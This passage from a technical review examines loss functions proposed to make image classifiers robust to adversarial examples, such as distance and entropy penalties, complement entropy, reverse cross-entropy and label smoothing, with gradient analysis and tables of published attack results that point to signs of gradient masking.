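Flattening A into B nearly doubles the smallest logit gap but reduces the distance by only 0.004. Softening B into C narrows the logit gap but reduces the distance by 0.105, about 25 times as much. Wang and colleagues base their argument for the penalty on the probabilities of the wrong classes, but it mainly affects the probability of the true class.

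The gradient of the penalty is further from the hypothesis still. Writing $S$ for the sum of squares, the derivative of the distance with respect to logit $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial d}{\partial z_k} = \frac{p_k\,(p_k - S)}{d}$$

For output A, this derivative is 0.087 for the true class, −0.077 for the runner-up and −0.0012 for each of the other wrong classes. Training moves against the gradient, so the penalty pushes the true class's logit down and the runner-up's logit up, about 64 times as hard as that of any other wrong class. Cross-entropy pushes the runner-up's logit down, with a derivative of 0.090. Once $\tau$ exceeds about 1.16, the penalty outweighs cross-entropy and the combined loss raises the runner-up's logit at this output, although the hypothesis was that a weaker runner-up makes the network safer.

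### The confidence that minimises the loss

The formula also gives the output that the loss favours for a training image. (This calculation, like the gradients above, follows from the formula and is not a result that Wang and colleagues report.) For any fixed $p_y$, the distance is smallest when the wrong classes are equal, each with probability $(1-p_y)/(K-1)$. Substituting these values gives, for $p_y$ of at least $1/K$,

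$$d = \sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}\,\Big(p_y - \frac{1}{K}\Big)$$

So the penalty rises in a straight line as the network becomes more confident. The slope of the whole loss with respect to $p_y$ is

$$-\frac{1}{p_y} + \tau\sqrt{\frac{K}{K-1}}$$

Setting this to zero, and remembering that a probability cannot exceed 1, gives the best confidence:

$$p_y^* = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}}\right\}$$

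For ten classes the square root is 0.949, so the ideal output is still full confidence in the true class when the weight is below about 0.95, as with plain cross-entropy. But the penalty can affect a network that trains for a limited time. For example, at $\tau = 0.9$ the pull towards higher confidence near $p_y = 1$ is only about a twentieth as strong as under cross-entropy alone.

Above that threshold the ideal confidence drops quickly:

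| Weight τ | True class | Each wrong class | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | unlimited |
| 1 | 0.949 | 0.006 | 5.11 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.058 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 0.190 | 0.090 | 0.75 |
| 9.5 or more | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the last row, the formula for $p_y^*$ would give a value below $1/K$, so the minimum stays at the uniform distribution and the classifier can't classify anything.

At $\tau = 2$ the wrong classes all have equal probability, but the logit gap of 2.09 is smaller than the 2.30 of output A, which has a strong runner-up. A network that reaches this minimum is more robust than one that produces output A only if its gradient gap has shrunk by more than its logit gap, which the loss does not require.

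Flattening the output need not reduce clean accuracy, since a class with probability 0.474 still ranks well above one with 0.058. Before choosing the loss, Wang and colleagues plotted the clean accuracy of several networks against the distance of their outputs from uniform. They found no significant positive correlation, and a negative correlation for one architecture, and concluded that the shape of the output may be independent of what makes a network accurate. This is plausible because accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability.

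### Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network (VGG) and a vision transformer (ViT), each with about 1.6 million parameters. They compared their loss with cross-entropy and with Generalized Cross Entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu designed in 2018 for training data with wrong labels. Only the loss function changed between runs. They repeated every experiment five times from different random weights and kept the clean accuracies within 0.5% of one another, usually within 0.1%. This matching strengthens the comparison, because a difference under attack can't come from one network being the better classifier.

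They attacked the networks with PGD and with iterative FGSM (the basic iterative method), but show only the iterative FGSM results in the main text. Their loss did better than both alternatives on both datasets, with VGG and with ViT. They present these results as plots, and the text gives neither the weight $\tau$ nor the perturbation bound, so it is hard to compare the improvement with that of other defences.

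The attacks are the weak point of the evaluation. As Wang and colleagues describe them, both start from the unmodified image and follow the gradient of the loss, so they are the kind of attack most likely to stall on a flattened output. Wang and colleagues report no random restarts and no attacks that target one wrong class at a time. They also did not run AutoAttack, although it had been available for three years.

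Results from the opposite penalty are another reason for caution. To address the runner-up problem, Cubuk and colleagues had penalised high entropy, making the network more confident and widening the gap between the top two logits. This also raised accuracy under white-box attacks on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it brought no significant improvement against black-box attacks. Clean accuracy did not fall on CIFAR-10, while one of the MNIST networks lost 0.8 percentage points. Penalties that pull the output in opposite directions have therefore both appeared to help against gradient attacks. Both also change the scale of the logits, which can weaken such attacks without removing any adversarial examples.

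Wang and colleagues present their loss as a way to avoid the computation that adversarial training requires, but they don't compare it with an adversarially trained network, so readers can't tell how much robustness a developer gives up by using the loss instead. They also give no training times to support their claim that the method works "without significant time consumption", though the claim is plausible for such a simple penalty.

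Wang and colleagues also used t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in the plane, to plot the networks' outputs before and after an attack. With the two older losses, the adversarial examples were scattered across the plot. With the new loss, they gathered at the tips of the clusters. Wang and colleagues suggest that this might help a system recognise adversarial examples, but leave that to future work. An attacker who knew about such a detector could look for examples that fall away from the tips.

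The other experiment added errors to the MNIST training labels. Every network lost accuracy as the errors increased, but the one with the distance penalty lost less. *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise* (2021) suggests a general reason for results like this. When outputs are close to uniform, the cross-entropies for the K possible labels add up to almost the same total, so the effects of randomly wrong labels nearly cancel out. Attackers don't choose their pixel changes at random, so tolerance of label noise is little evidence of robustness to adversarial examples.

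### A version for models that write text

The only later work that appears to build on the loss comes from the same group. *Partially Recentralization Softmax Loss for Vision-Language Models Robustness* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to ViT-GPT2, which writes image captions, and BLIP2-OPT, which answers questions about images. Such models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using a softmax over the whole vocabulary to choose each one.

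The new penalty leaves out the correct token. It takes a fixed number of the most likely wrong tokens and measures how far their probabilities lie above the smallest in the group. The penalty therefore falls when the leading wrong tokens become equally likely or all become improbable, but no longer when the model merely becomes less sure of the right answer. This makes it much closer to the original argument about the runner-up.

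Wang, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the models with this loss and attacked the pictures with the basic iterative method. They scored the models' text before and after the attack with several standard automatic measures of text quality. After two rounds of attack, 59.6% of the outputs from the captioning model trained with ordinary cross-entropy scored below 0.70, compared with less than 50% for the models trained with the penalty. Robustness also seemed to improve as the penalty covered more tokens, from 6 to 20 to 100.

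However, a two-round attack is very weak, and the results again include neither random restarts nor an adversarially trained model. As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a test of either version of the loss.

### The entropy-based confidence penalty

An older relative of the loss has faced stronger attacks. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, subtracted the entropy of the output, $H(p)$, from cross-entropy:

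$$L = -\ln p_y - \beta H(p)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The entropy of $p$ equals $\ln K$ minus the divergence from $p$ to the uniform distribution, so this confidence penalty also penalises distance from uniform, but with a different measure of distance. Label smoothing is equivalent to penalising the divergence from the uniform distribution to $p$.

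Pereyra and colleagues wanted networks that make fewer mistakes on new data, and did not test them against adversarial attacks. On MNIST, the penalty gave a test error of 1.17%, compared with 1.28% for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images), adding the penalty to dropout cut the error from 7.04% to 6.77%. With augmentation, the penalty gave no improvement.

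They also give a reason to be wary of flattening. A network that is given an image of a BMW and assigns "Audi" a probability of one in a thousand and "carrot" one in a billion has learned that a BMW is more like an Audi than a carrot. A network with those two probabilities swapped is worse, even if it is equally confident about the BMW. Yet the penalty itself, like the distance penalty, pulls the probabilities of the wrong classes together.

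Entropy responds to flattening much more strongly than Euclidean distance does. Flattening output A into B raises the entropy by 0.17, and softening B into C raises it by 0.40, about 2.4 times as much. With Euclidean distance the factor was 25. The entropy penalty still raises the runner-up's logit fastest. The derivative of the entropy with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k(-\ln p_k - H)$, which for output A is 0.18 for the runner-up and 0.008 for each of the other wrong classes.

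The two penalties also differ at small weights, because the entropy penalty has no threshold below which full confidence remains ideal. When the wrong classes are equally likely, the loss with the entropy penalty is lowest where the logit gap equals $1/(\beta p_y)$, which is finite for any positive $\beta$. For ten classes and $\beta = 2$, the best confidence in the true class is about 0.33, with a logit gap of 1.5. The Euclidean penalty has the same ideal output when $\tau$ is about 2.85. Networks trained with the two losses could still behave differently away from the training images, but a test of the entropy penalty at this weight is the closest available substitute for an independent test of a strong distance penalty.

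Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran such a test with $\beta = 2$ in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They trained a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and attacked it with perturbations of up to 8/255. They generated the examples for the transferred attacks on a network with ordinary training.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Entropy penalty |
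|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 94.78% | 94.71% |
| PGD, 10 steps | below 0.1% | 37.49% |
| PGD, 20 steps | below 0.1% | 14.59% |
| PGD, 40 steps | below 0.1% | 5.01% |
| PGD on a margin loss, 40 steps | below 0.1% | 6.70% |
| Transferred, 10 steps | 7.57% | 13.26% |
| Transferred, 20 steps | 3.12% | 7.43% |

Under a ten-step attack, the classifier had 37% robust accuracy with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Each step covered a tenth of the perturbation bound, so ten steps were only just enough to get from the original image to the edge of the allowed region. With 40 steps, nearly all of the apparent robustness disappeared.

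In the ten-step results, the transferred attack did far more damage than the white-box one, which is a common sign of gradient masking. Jin and colleagues found another sign when they tried 10,000 random changes to each image on which their gradient attacks had failed. This search found adversarial examples for about 6% of the images for the network with the entropy penalty, but none for an adversarially trained network.

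Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone gives robustness only to small changes. At 4/255, the CIFAR-10 network still had 21.12% accuracy after 40 steps. Even this may not carry over to harder problems, as the corresponding figure was 1.08% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They didn't use AutoAttack, so the true figures may be lower.

They also investigated why the robustness was so fragile, using 2,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The penalty cut the average logit gap from 10.55 to 1.31, close to the 1.5 that the formula gives for training images. The slopes of the logits at those images shrank even more, from 72.3 to 3.4, so the average ratio of gap to slope rose from 0.19 to 2.81. This ratio is similar to the linear estimate in the previous section, but it uses the total length of the pixel change instead of the largest change to any pixel. By that measure, the penalised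 network should have been over four times as hard to fool as an adversarially trained one, whose ratio was 0.64. Under a 20-step attack, however, its accuracy was 16.6%, compared with 59.1% for the adversarially trained network.

The estimate fails because it assumes that the logits change roughly linearly around the image. Jin and colleagues compared the actual change in the logits between an image and an adversarial example with the change predicted from the slopes at the original image. The error was 4.4 times the predicted change for the ordinary network, 4.6 times for the adversarially trained one and 52.5 times for the one with the entropy penalty. The penalty had reduced the slopes almost to zero at the images themselves, but a short distance away the logits were still as easy, or nearly as easy, to change as without it. Across the test images, the correlation between the ratio and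 the actual distance to an adversarial example dropped from 0.83 with ordinary training to 0.48 with the penalty.

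## Flattening the probabilities of the wrong classes

The distance and entropy penalties both lower the network's confidence in the true class, and when one wrong class stands out, they raise that class's logit. *Complement Objective Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids both side effects by leaving the true class out of the calculation.

### Complement entropy

They rescale the K − 1 wrong-class probabilities so that they sum to 1, then take the entropy of the result:

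$$q_j = \frac{p_j}{1-p_y}, \qquad H_c = -\sum_{j \neq y} q_j \ln q_j$$

This complement entropy is largest, at $\ln(K-1)$, when the wrong classes are equally likely. In output A from the earlier tables, the wrong classes share a probability of 0.10 and the runner-up has 0.09 of it, so the runner-up's rescaled probability is 0.9 and $H_c$ is 0.53. Outputs B and C both reach the ten-class maximum of 2.20, although B is more confident than C.

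Confidence makes no difference because the true class's logit cancels when the softmax formula is substituted, leaving $q_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i}$. The derivative of $H_c$ with respect to wrong logit $j$ is $q_j(-\ln q_j - H_c)$. For output A, that is −0.385 for the runner-up and 0.048 for each of the other eight wrong classes. Training raises $H_c$, so it pushes the runner-up's logit down and the other wrong classes' logits up. Wang and colleagues' runner-up argument supports this effect, but their own penalty does the reverse at the same output.

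Complement entropy can't train a classifier by itself, though. A network that ignores the picture and gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 reaches the maximum on every image. So does one that gives the true class nothing and each of the other nine a ninth. Complement Objective Training therefore alternates it with cross-entropy. For each batch of images, the trainer does two things:

1. Compute the cross-entropy and update the weights to lower it.
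2. Run the batch through the network again, compute the complement entropy, and update the weights to raise it.

The second pass makes training take about 1.6 times as long. Chen, Wang and colleagues also divide $H_c$ by K − 1, which balances the two objectives without retuning the learning rate. The divided term is at most 0.24 with ten classes and at most 0.007 with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection.

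They mainly aimed to improve accuracy on clean images, and usually did so slightly. A ResNet-110 averaged 6.99% error on CIFAR-10 over five runs, compared with 7.56% for ordinary training. The figures were 4.34% and 4.40% for a WideResNet, and 24.4% and 24.7% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The largest gain they claim on CIFAR-10 is a 12.5% cut in the error of a ResNeXt-29, but this uses the best of the five runs, and the average error gives a cut of 9.8%.

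They also tested five CIFAR-10 networks against FGSM with changes of up to 0.1. For the transferred attack, they built the examples on the ordinary network of the same architecture. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates.

| Network | Ordinary training | Complement objective, white-box | Complement objective, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 37.77% | 47.28% | 45.04% |
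| PreAct ResNet-18 | 34.40% | 43.83% | 40.61% |
| ResNeXt-29 | 29.76% | 38.45% | 34.17% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 40.61% | 44.47% | 42.67% |
| DenseNet-BC-121 | 34.03% | 44.01% | 37.60% |

The complement objective helped in every row, but the transferred attack also did more damage than the white-box attack in every row. Athalye and colleagues list this second result as a warning sign. It may be due to the design of the white-box attack, which followed the sum of the gradients of both training objectives. Chen, Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the complement gradient may "push away" the cross-entropy gradient. An attacker would avoid this problem by leaving out the complement gradient.

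The only iterative attack used transferred examples, which were built on other networks. After ten steps, the networks trained with the complement objective were 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary networks, a small margin for transferred examples.

Much of the same team ran the missing white-box tests later that year. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations bounded at 0.04 (about 10/255), Chen, Liang and colleagues found that a network trained with the complement objective kept 33.62% accuracy under FGSM and 7.49% under ten steps of the basic iterative method. Its accuracy fell to zero under 40 steps of the momentum iterative method, which carries part of each step's direction into the next.

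### Guided Complement Entropy

Chen, Liang and colleagues suspected that the two alternating updates were competing with each other, so they combined the two aims in one loss, Guided Complement Entropy. For a single image it is

$$L = -\,p_y^{\alpha} \cdot \frac{H_c}{\ln(K-1)}$$

Dividing by $\ln(K-1)$ puts the flatness of the wrong classes on a scale from 0 to 1 for any number of classes, so the same learning schedule works on different datasets. This flatness is multiplied by the guiding factor $p_y^\alpha$, with α between 0 and 1, which grows with the probability of the true class. The minus sign turns the product into a loss with a minimum of −1. The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, and minimising it would make the probabilities of the wrong classes less equal, but the paper's text gives a range of 0 to −1, which matches the version here.

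With α = 1/3, the three example outputs give these values:

| Output | Guiding factor | Flatness | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| B (A flattened) | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 | −0.97 |
| C (B softened) | 0.93 | 1 | 0.93 | −0.93 |

Flattening A into B lowers the loss by 0.73, while softening B into C raises it by only 0.04. By contrast, softening changed the Euclidean distance penalty about 25 times as much as flattening did. The gradients at output A also differ, with Guided Complement Entropy pushing the runner-up's logit down about 23 times as hard as it pushes the true class's logit up.

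The exponent α determines how much the loss depends on confidence. At α = 0, the guiding factor is always 1, leaving only complement entropy. At α = 1, the product rises linearly with $p_y$ when the wrong classes have equal probabilities. With smaller exponents, most of the rise happens at low confidence. A uniform ten-class output scores 0.79 out of 1 with α = 1/10, so the network has little to gain by learning the right answer. With α = 1/3, the same output scores 0.46. Chen, Liang and colleagues recommend an exponent that is neither close to 1 nor very small, and used 1/3 for their attack tests.

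The guiding factor also changes which images have the most influence on training. When the wrong classes have equal probabilities, the gradient on the true class's logit is $\alpha p_y^{\alpha}$ times as large as under cross-entropy. At α = 1/3, the gradient for an image with $p_y = 0.5$ is about four times as large as for one with $p_y = 0.001$. Cross-entropy instead gives the largest gradients to the images that the network gets most wrong. Chen, Liang and colleagues intended this change, arguing that flattening the wrong classes matters less while the network is still unsure of an image. When the wrong classes are equally likely, the loss keeps falling as $p_y$ approaches 1, so it doesn't favour a finite logit gap as a strong distance penalty does.

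The error rates on clean images show how sensitive the loss is to α:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | α = 1/2 | α = 1/3 | α = 1/4 | α = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80% | 0.61% | 0.67% | 0.64% | 0.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.99% | 9.18% | 7.18% | 6.93% | 6.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.90% | 40.59% | 31.75% | 31.80% | 31.48% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.54% | 43.36% | 38.56% | 38.69% | 38.26% |

Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures. With α at 1/3 or below, the loss did at least as well as cross-entropy on every dataset, although some differences are tiny and the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. With α at 1/2, it did worse on all three colour datasets, by almost nine points on CIFAR-100. The weak pull on low probabilities may be part of the reason. If a network starts by giving each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01, it gets 5% of the cross-entropy pull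 at α = 1/2 and 7% at α = 1/3, whereas with ten classes the two exponents give nearly the same pull.

### Reading the attack results

Chen, Liang and colleagues attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with several white-box methods. The table gives accuracy at a bound of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.04 for CIFAR-10, except in the last row, which shows the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack has no fixed bound because it searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.

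| Attack | MNIST, cross-entropy | MNIST, Guided Complement Entropy | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, Guided Complement Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.99% | 47.21% | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| Basic iterative, 10 steps | 0.01% | 33.45% | 0.25% | 19.59% |
| Momentum iterative, 40 steps | 0.01% | 38.78% | 0.0% | 15.44% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.0% | 2.22% | 0.0% | 5.91% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.0% | 25.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

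Accuracy was higher with Guided Complement Entropy in every row, but the size of the gain depends heavily on where the attack starts. The basic and momentum methods start at the original image, and PGD starts at a random point in the box. On MNIST, the model trained with Guided Complement Entropy kept 38.78% accuracy under the momentum method and 2.22% under PGD. Both attacks took 40 steps, so the length of the search doesn't explain the difference. With cross-entropy, the starting point made no difference to accuracy.

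Results with a larger bound also support this. Raising the MNIST bound from 0.2 to 0.3 reduced accuracy only from 34.49% to 33.45% under the basic method and from 39.81% to 38.78% under the momentum method, but from 9.55% to 2.22% under PGD. For roughly a third of the digits, the gradient at the original image seems not to help the attack find an adversarial example. The directions towards the nine wrong classes may be cancelling out, as they can when the output is flat, or the network may be so confident that its gradients round to zero. These results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

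The Carlini–Wagner attack failed on a quarter of the MNIST images even though it was unbounded, which is another warning sign of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also counts a large drop in accuracy under a stronger attack as a sign of masking, and the MNIST network shows such a drop too. On CIFAR-10, the unbounded attack nearly always succeeded, but a random start still cut accuracy from 15.44% to 5.91%.

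It is also unclear which loss the attacks used to compute gradients. The paper defines the attacks using "the training loss function", which for these networks would be Guided Complement Entropy, and specifies cross-entropy only for its tests of adversarially trained networks. The gradients of the two losses point in the same direction when the output is perfectly flat. Once one wrong class becomes more probable than the others, an attack on Guided Complement Entropy does much to widen that class's lead over the other wrong classes and comparatively little to lower the true class's score.

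The 5.91% is therefore best read as an upper bound. Chen, Liang and colleagues mention no repeated random starts and no PGD runs that targeted each wrong class in turn. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack result for this loss or for complement entropy.

### A retest on larger datasets

On datasets with more classes, the original paper reported results only for the PGD attack. At a bound of 0.04, the network trained with Guided Complement Entropy had 2.94% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 9.52% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.04% and 0.0% for cross-entropy. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, trained their own networks with both losses and used smaller bounds and ten attack steps. They also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs without needing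 access to its internals.

| Test | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, Guided Complement Entropy | Tiny ImageNet, cross-entropy | Tiny ImageNet, Guided Complement Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 40.2% | 64.5% | 38.2% | 32.8% |
| PGD, bound 0.005 | 11.4% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 8.9% |
| PGD, bound 0.015 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| SPSA, bound 0.015 | 3.9% | 11.5% | 6.3% | 7.3% |

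The CIFAR-100 comparison makes Guided Complement Entropy look better than it should because the cross-entropy baseline was weak. It classified only 40.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 68.1% in the original paper. On Tiny ImageNet, where the baseline was closer to normal for the dataset, Guided Complement Entropy lost 5.4 points of clean accuracy and gained almost no accuracy under attack. Its accuracy under PGD was 1.0%, far below the 9.52% in the original paper, even though the attack was allowed less than half the perturbation and a quarter of the steps. Differences in architecture or training could explain this, but that would mean the benefit of the loss isn't very dependable.

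Li and colleagues suggest that flattening helps less when there are many classes because the true class then tends to have a lower probability, which narrows its lead over the runner-up even when the wrong classes are equal. They propose penalising a narrow lead directly:

$$\sum_{j \neq y} \max(0,\; p_j + 0.995 - p_y)$$

The sum doesn't single out the runner-up as intended. As long as $p_y$ is below 0.995, every term in the sum is positive, and the wrong-class probabilities add up to $1 - p_y$ however they are divided. Outputs A and B both score 0.955. A second term in the loss penalises large logit gaps, so any extra robustness may come from that term.

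Li and colleagues' own results also suggest that the new loss may mask gradients. On CIFAR-100 at a bound of 0.015, it left 52.6% accuracy under PGD but 22.1% under SPSA, so an attacker without the gradient did much better than one with it. Li and colleagues argue that their method doesn't mask gradients, since iterative attacks did more damage than FGSM. But on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, FGSM did more damage at a bound of 0.3, leaving 34.1% accuracy compared with 60.5% under the basic iterative method.

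### Reverse cross-entropy

An earlier loss, from *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017), produces the same flat shape for a different purpose. It was meant to make altered images easier to detect, so that a system could decline to answer and perhaps hand over to a person.

If a classifier gives the wrong classes nearly equal probabilities on every normal image, a detector can reject any input where they are unequal. The smallest change that causes a mistake usually raises one wrong class above the rest, which the detector would catch. To evade it, the attacker has to raise all the wrong classes together, and they match the true class only when all K classes have probability 1/K. This takes a larger change to the image, and such low confidence is itself suspicious. Pang and colleagues measure the evenness with the formula for complement entropy,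 but they leave out the predicted class instead of the true one, which a detector doesn't know.

They could have added a flattening term to cross-entropy, but they show that this amounts to label smoothing and stops the ideal output short of full confidence. Reverse cross-entropy gets around the problem in two steps:

1. Train the network on reversed targets, with 0 for the true class and 1/(K − 1) for each wrong class. The loss is $-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq y} \ln p_j$, and the result is a network that gives the true class the lowest probability.
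2. Multiply the logits by −1 before applying softmax, so that the lowest score becomes the highest.

If a trained ten-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.001 and the wrong classes between 0.110 and 0.112, negating the logits raises the true class to about 0.925 and shrinks the spread among the wrong classes from 0.002 to about 0.00015. Pang and colleagues prove more generally that if every probability is within a small error $\eta$ of its reversed target, the final output is within $\eta(K-1)^2$ of full confidence in the true class, and no two wrong classes differ by more than $2\eta^2(K-1)^2$. As $\eta$ shrinks, the wrong classes therefore even out faster than the true class approaches 1.

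Clean accuracy hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the error went from 7.13% to 7.02% for a ResNet-32 and from 6.49% to 6.60% for a ResNet-56.

For their main detector, Pang and colleagues used an existing method called kernel density, which measures how close an input's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the predicted label. An input far from all of them gets a low score. They also tried the entropy of the wrong classes as a detector. The table gives each detector's AUC on CIFAR-10, which is the percentage chance that it ranks a random normal image above a random adversarial one. Guessing would score 50. The attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

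| Attack | Entropy, ordinary training | Entropy, reverse cross-entropy | Density, ordinary training | Density, reverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.9 | 91.4 | 99.7 | 98.0 |
| Basic iterative | 64.6 | 70.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 50.2 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | 28.8 | 53.6 | 75.4 | 91.8 |

The loss clearly made the entropy of the wrong classes more informative, but that entropy was barely better than guessing against high-confidence examples, and density worked better in every row.

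Detection is harder when the attacker knows about the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already shown that the density detector on an ordinary MNIST network could be beaten by adding a term to the Carlini–Wagner attack that raises the density score. Pang and colleagues ran this modified attack on their own defence, with up to 10,000 iterations in each of nine rounds. They counted an altered image as evading the detector if it scored above the median of the training images. Nearly every example did so with ordinary training, while reverse cross-entropy kept 77% of the MNIST examples below the median but only 12% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

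Even these shares overstate the protection. A detector with its threshold at the median would reject half of the normal training images, and a more practical threshold would let more adversarial examples through.

The attack did have to change the images more. On a scale of 0 to 255, the average distortion (the root mean square change per pixel value) rose from 17.1 to 31.6 on MNIST and from 1.26 to 3.89 on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues argue that the altered images have visible noise and so aren't strictly adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10 the increase isn't very reassuring, because 3.89 is still less than half the distortion of an attack that changes every value by the customary 8.

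The examples that evaded the density detector had low confidence, so a second check on confidence could still catch them. When Pang and colleagues changed the attack to also target high confidence, none of its examples scored above the median density. But the same was true of the network with ordinary training, so the result is not evidence for reverse cross-entropy. It could also reflect the difficulty of meeting all the attack's goals at once.

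AutoAttack wouldn't settle the question, since its four attacks are designed only to change the label, not to evade a detector. An attack designed for this defence would be more informative. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tailors its attacks to each defence, but tests a different loss, the Max-Mahalanobis center loss, as its example of a defence that replaces cross-entropy.

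In the NIPS reviews of *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2018), one reviewer asked how much of the protection came from the loss and how much from the detector. Another pointed out that if the detector is easy to set off, an attacker could do serious harm without causing a wrong answer, by making the system reject its inputs so that it can't be used.

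## Softening labels and shrinking logits

Label smoothing changes the training targets to make the network less confident, unlike reverse cross-entropy, which also changes the targets but still produces a fully confident network. Many developers already use label smoothing because it tends to improve accuracy on new images, so using it for any protection it gives against adversarial examples would have almost no drawbacks. Logit squeezing has much the same effect on the output but penalises the logits directly.

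### Defensive distillation

Both methods have a forerunner in defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues published in 2016. It has three steps:

1. Train a network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even.
2. Train another network at the same temperature, using the probabilities from step 1 as its labels.
3. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the network from step 2.

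A network trained with defensive distillation learns logits that suit a high temperature. When they are no longer divided by that temperature, they are so far apart that softmax gives values very close to 0 and 1, and the gradient of cross-entropy is almost zero. Goibert and Dohmatob describe distillation as an effective defence until the Carlini–Wagner attack broke it. That attack compares the logits directly, so it still has a useful gradient when the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero.

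Label smoothing doesn't require the extra network used in distillation. Shafahi and colleagues trace its use as a defence to Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, who proposed it in 2016 as a replacement that takes less compute.

### The logit gap under label smoothing

Ordinary training has a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes away a share α of this and divides it equally among all K classes:

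$$t_y = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad t_j = \frac{\alpha}{K} \;\text{ for each wrong class } j$$

The loss is still cross-entropy, $-\sum_k t_k \ln p_k$, but with these targets as $t_k$. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class has a target of 0.91 and each wrong class has a target of 0.01.

Fu and colleagues rewrite the loss in terms of the logit gaps $M_j = z_y - z_j$:

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-M_j}\Big) + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{j \neq y} M_j$$

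The first term is ordinary cross-entropy, which falls as the gaps grow. The second term rises with the gaps, and it keeps rising at the same rate while the pull of cross-entropy fades. The derivative of the whole loss with respect to $M_j$ is $\alpha/K - p_j$, so the minimum is where every wrong class has a probability of exactly $\alpha/K$. The logit gap is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, which gives

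$$M = \ln\frac{1-\alpha+\alpha/K}{\alpha/K} = \ln\Big(1 + \frac{K(1-\alpha)}{\alpha}\Big)$$

Fu and colleagues also measured the approximate range of the logits in trained networks. The table compares the width of that range with the gap from the formula for ten classes.

| α | Target, true class | Target, each wrong class | Logit gap from the formula | Measured logits | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
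| 0 | 1 | 0 | unlimited | −5.00 to 15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.51 | −0.55 to 4.5 | 5.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 3.71 | −0.45 to 3.5 | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.40 | −0.30 to 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | −0.08 to 0.7 | 0.78 |

Label smoothing controls the logit gap about as well as the theory predicts. But raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 makes the gap six times smaller, so the network becomes more robust only if its gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor.

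Papers define α in two ways. The α values from Fu and colleagues and from Shafahi and colleagues follow the formula above. Goibert and Dohmatob instead divide α among the wrong classes only, so the true class keeps exactly 1 − α. Under their definition, α = 0.9 with ten classes would make all the targets equal, and the network could learn nothing.

### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, came across their cheap defences while testing an expensive one. Their main method trains a network to give an image and its adversarial version similar logits. To find out how much the pairing itself contributed, they also tried it on random pairs of unmodified images. This is clean logit pairing. For a batch of $m$ images it adds the penalty

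$$\lambda \cdot \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2} \big\| z(x_i) - z(x_{i+m/2}) \big\|^2$$

Most random pairs belong to different classes, so the penalty pulls together logits that cross-entropy is pushing apart. For two images drawn independently, the expected squared difference between their logits is twice the variance of the logits, so the penalty limits how much the logits vary from image to image.

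To their surprise, this worked well against their attacks. Kannan and colleagues suspected that it did so by keeping the logits small, and tested the idea with a penalty on the size of the logits, which they named logit squeezing. In the form that Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) analyse in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, the loss is

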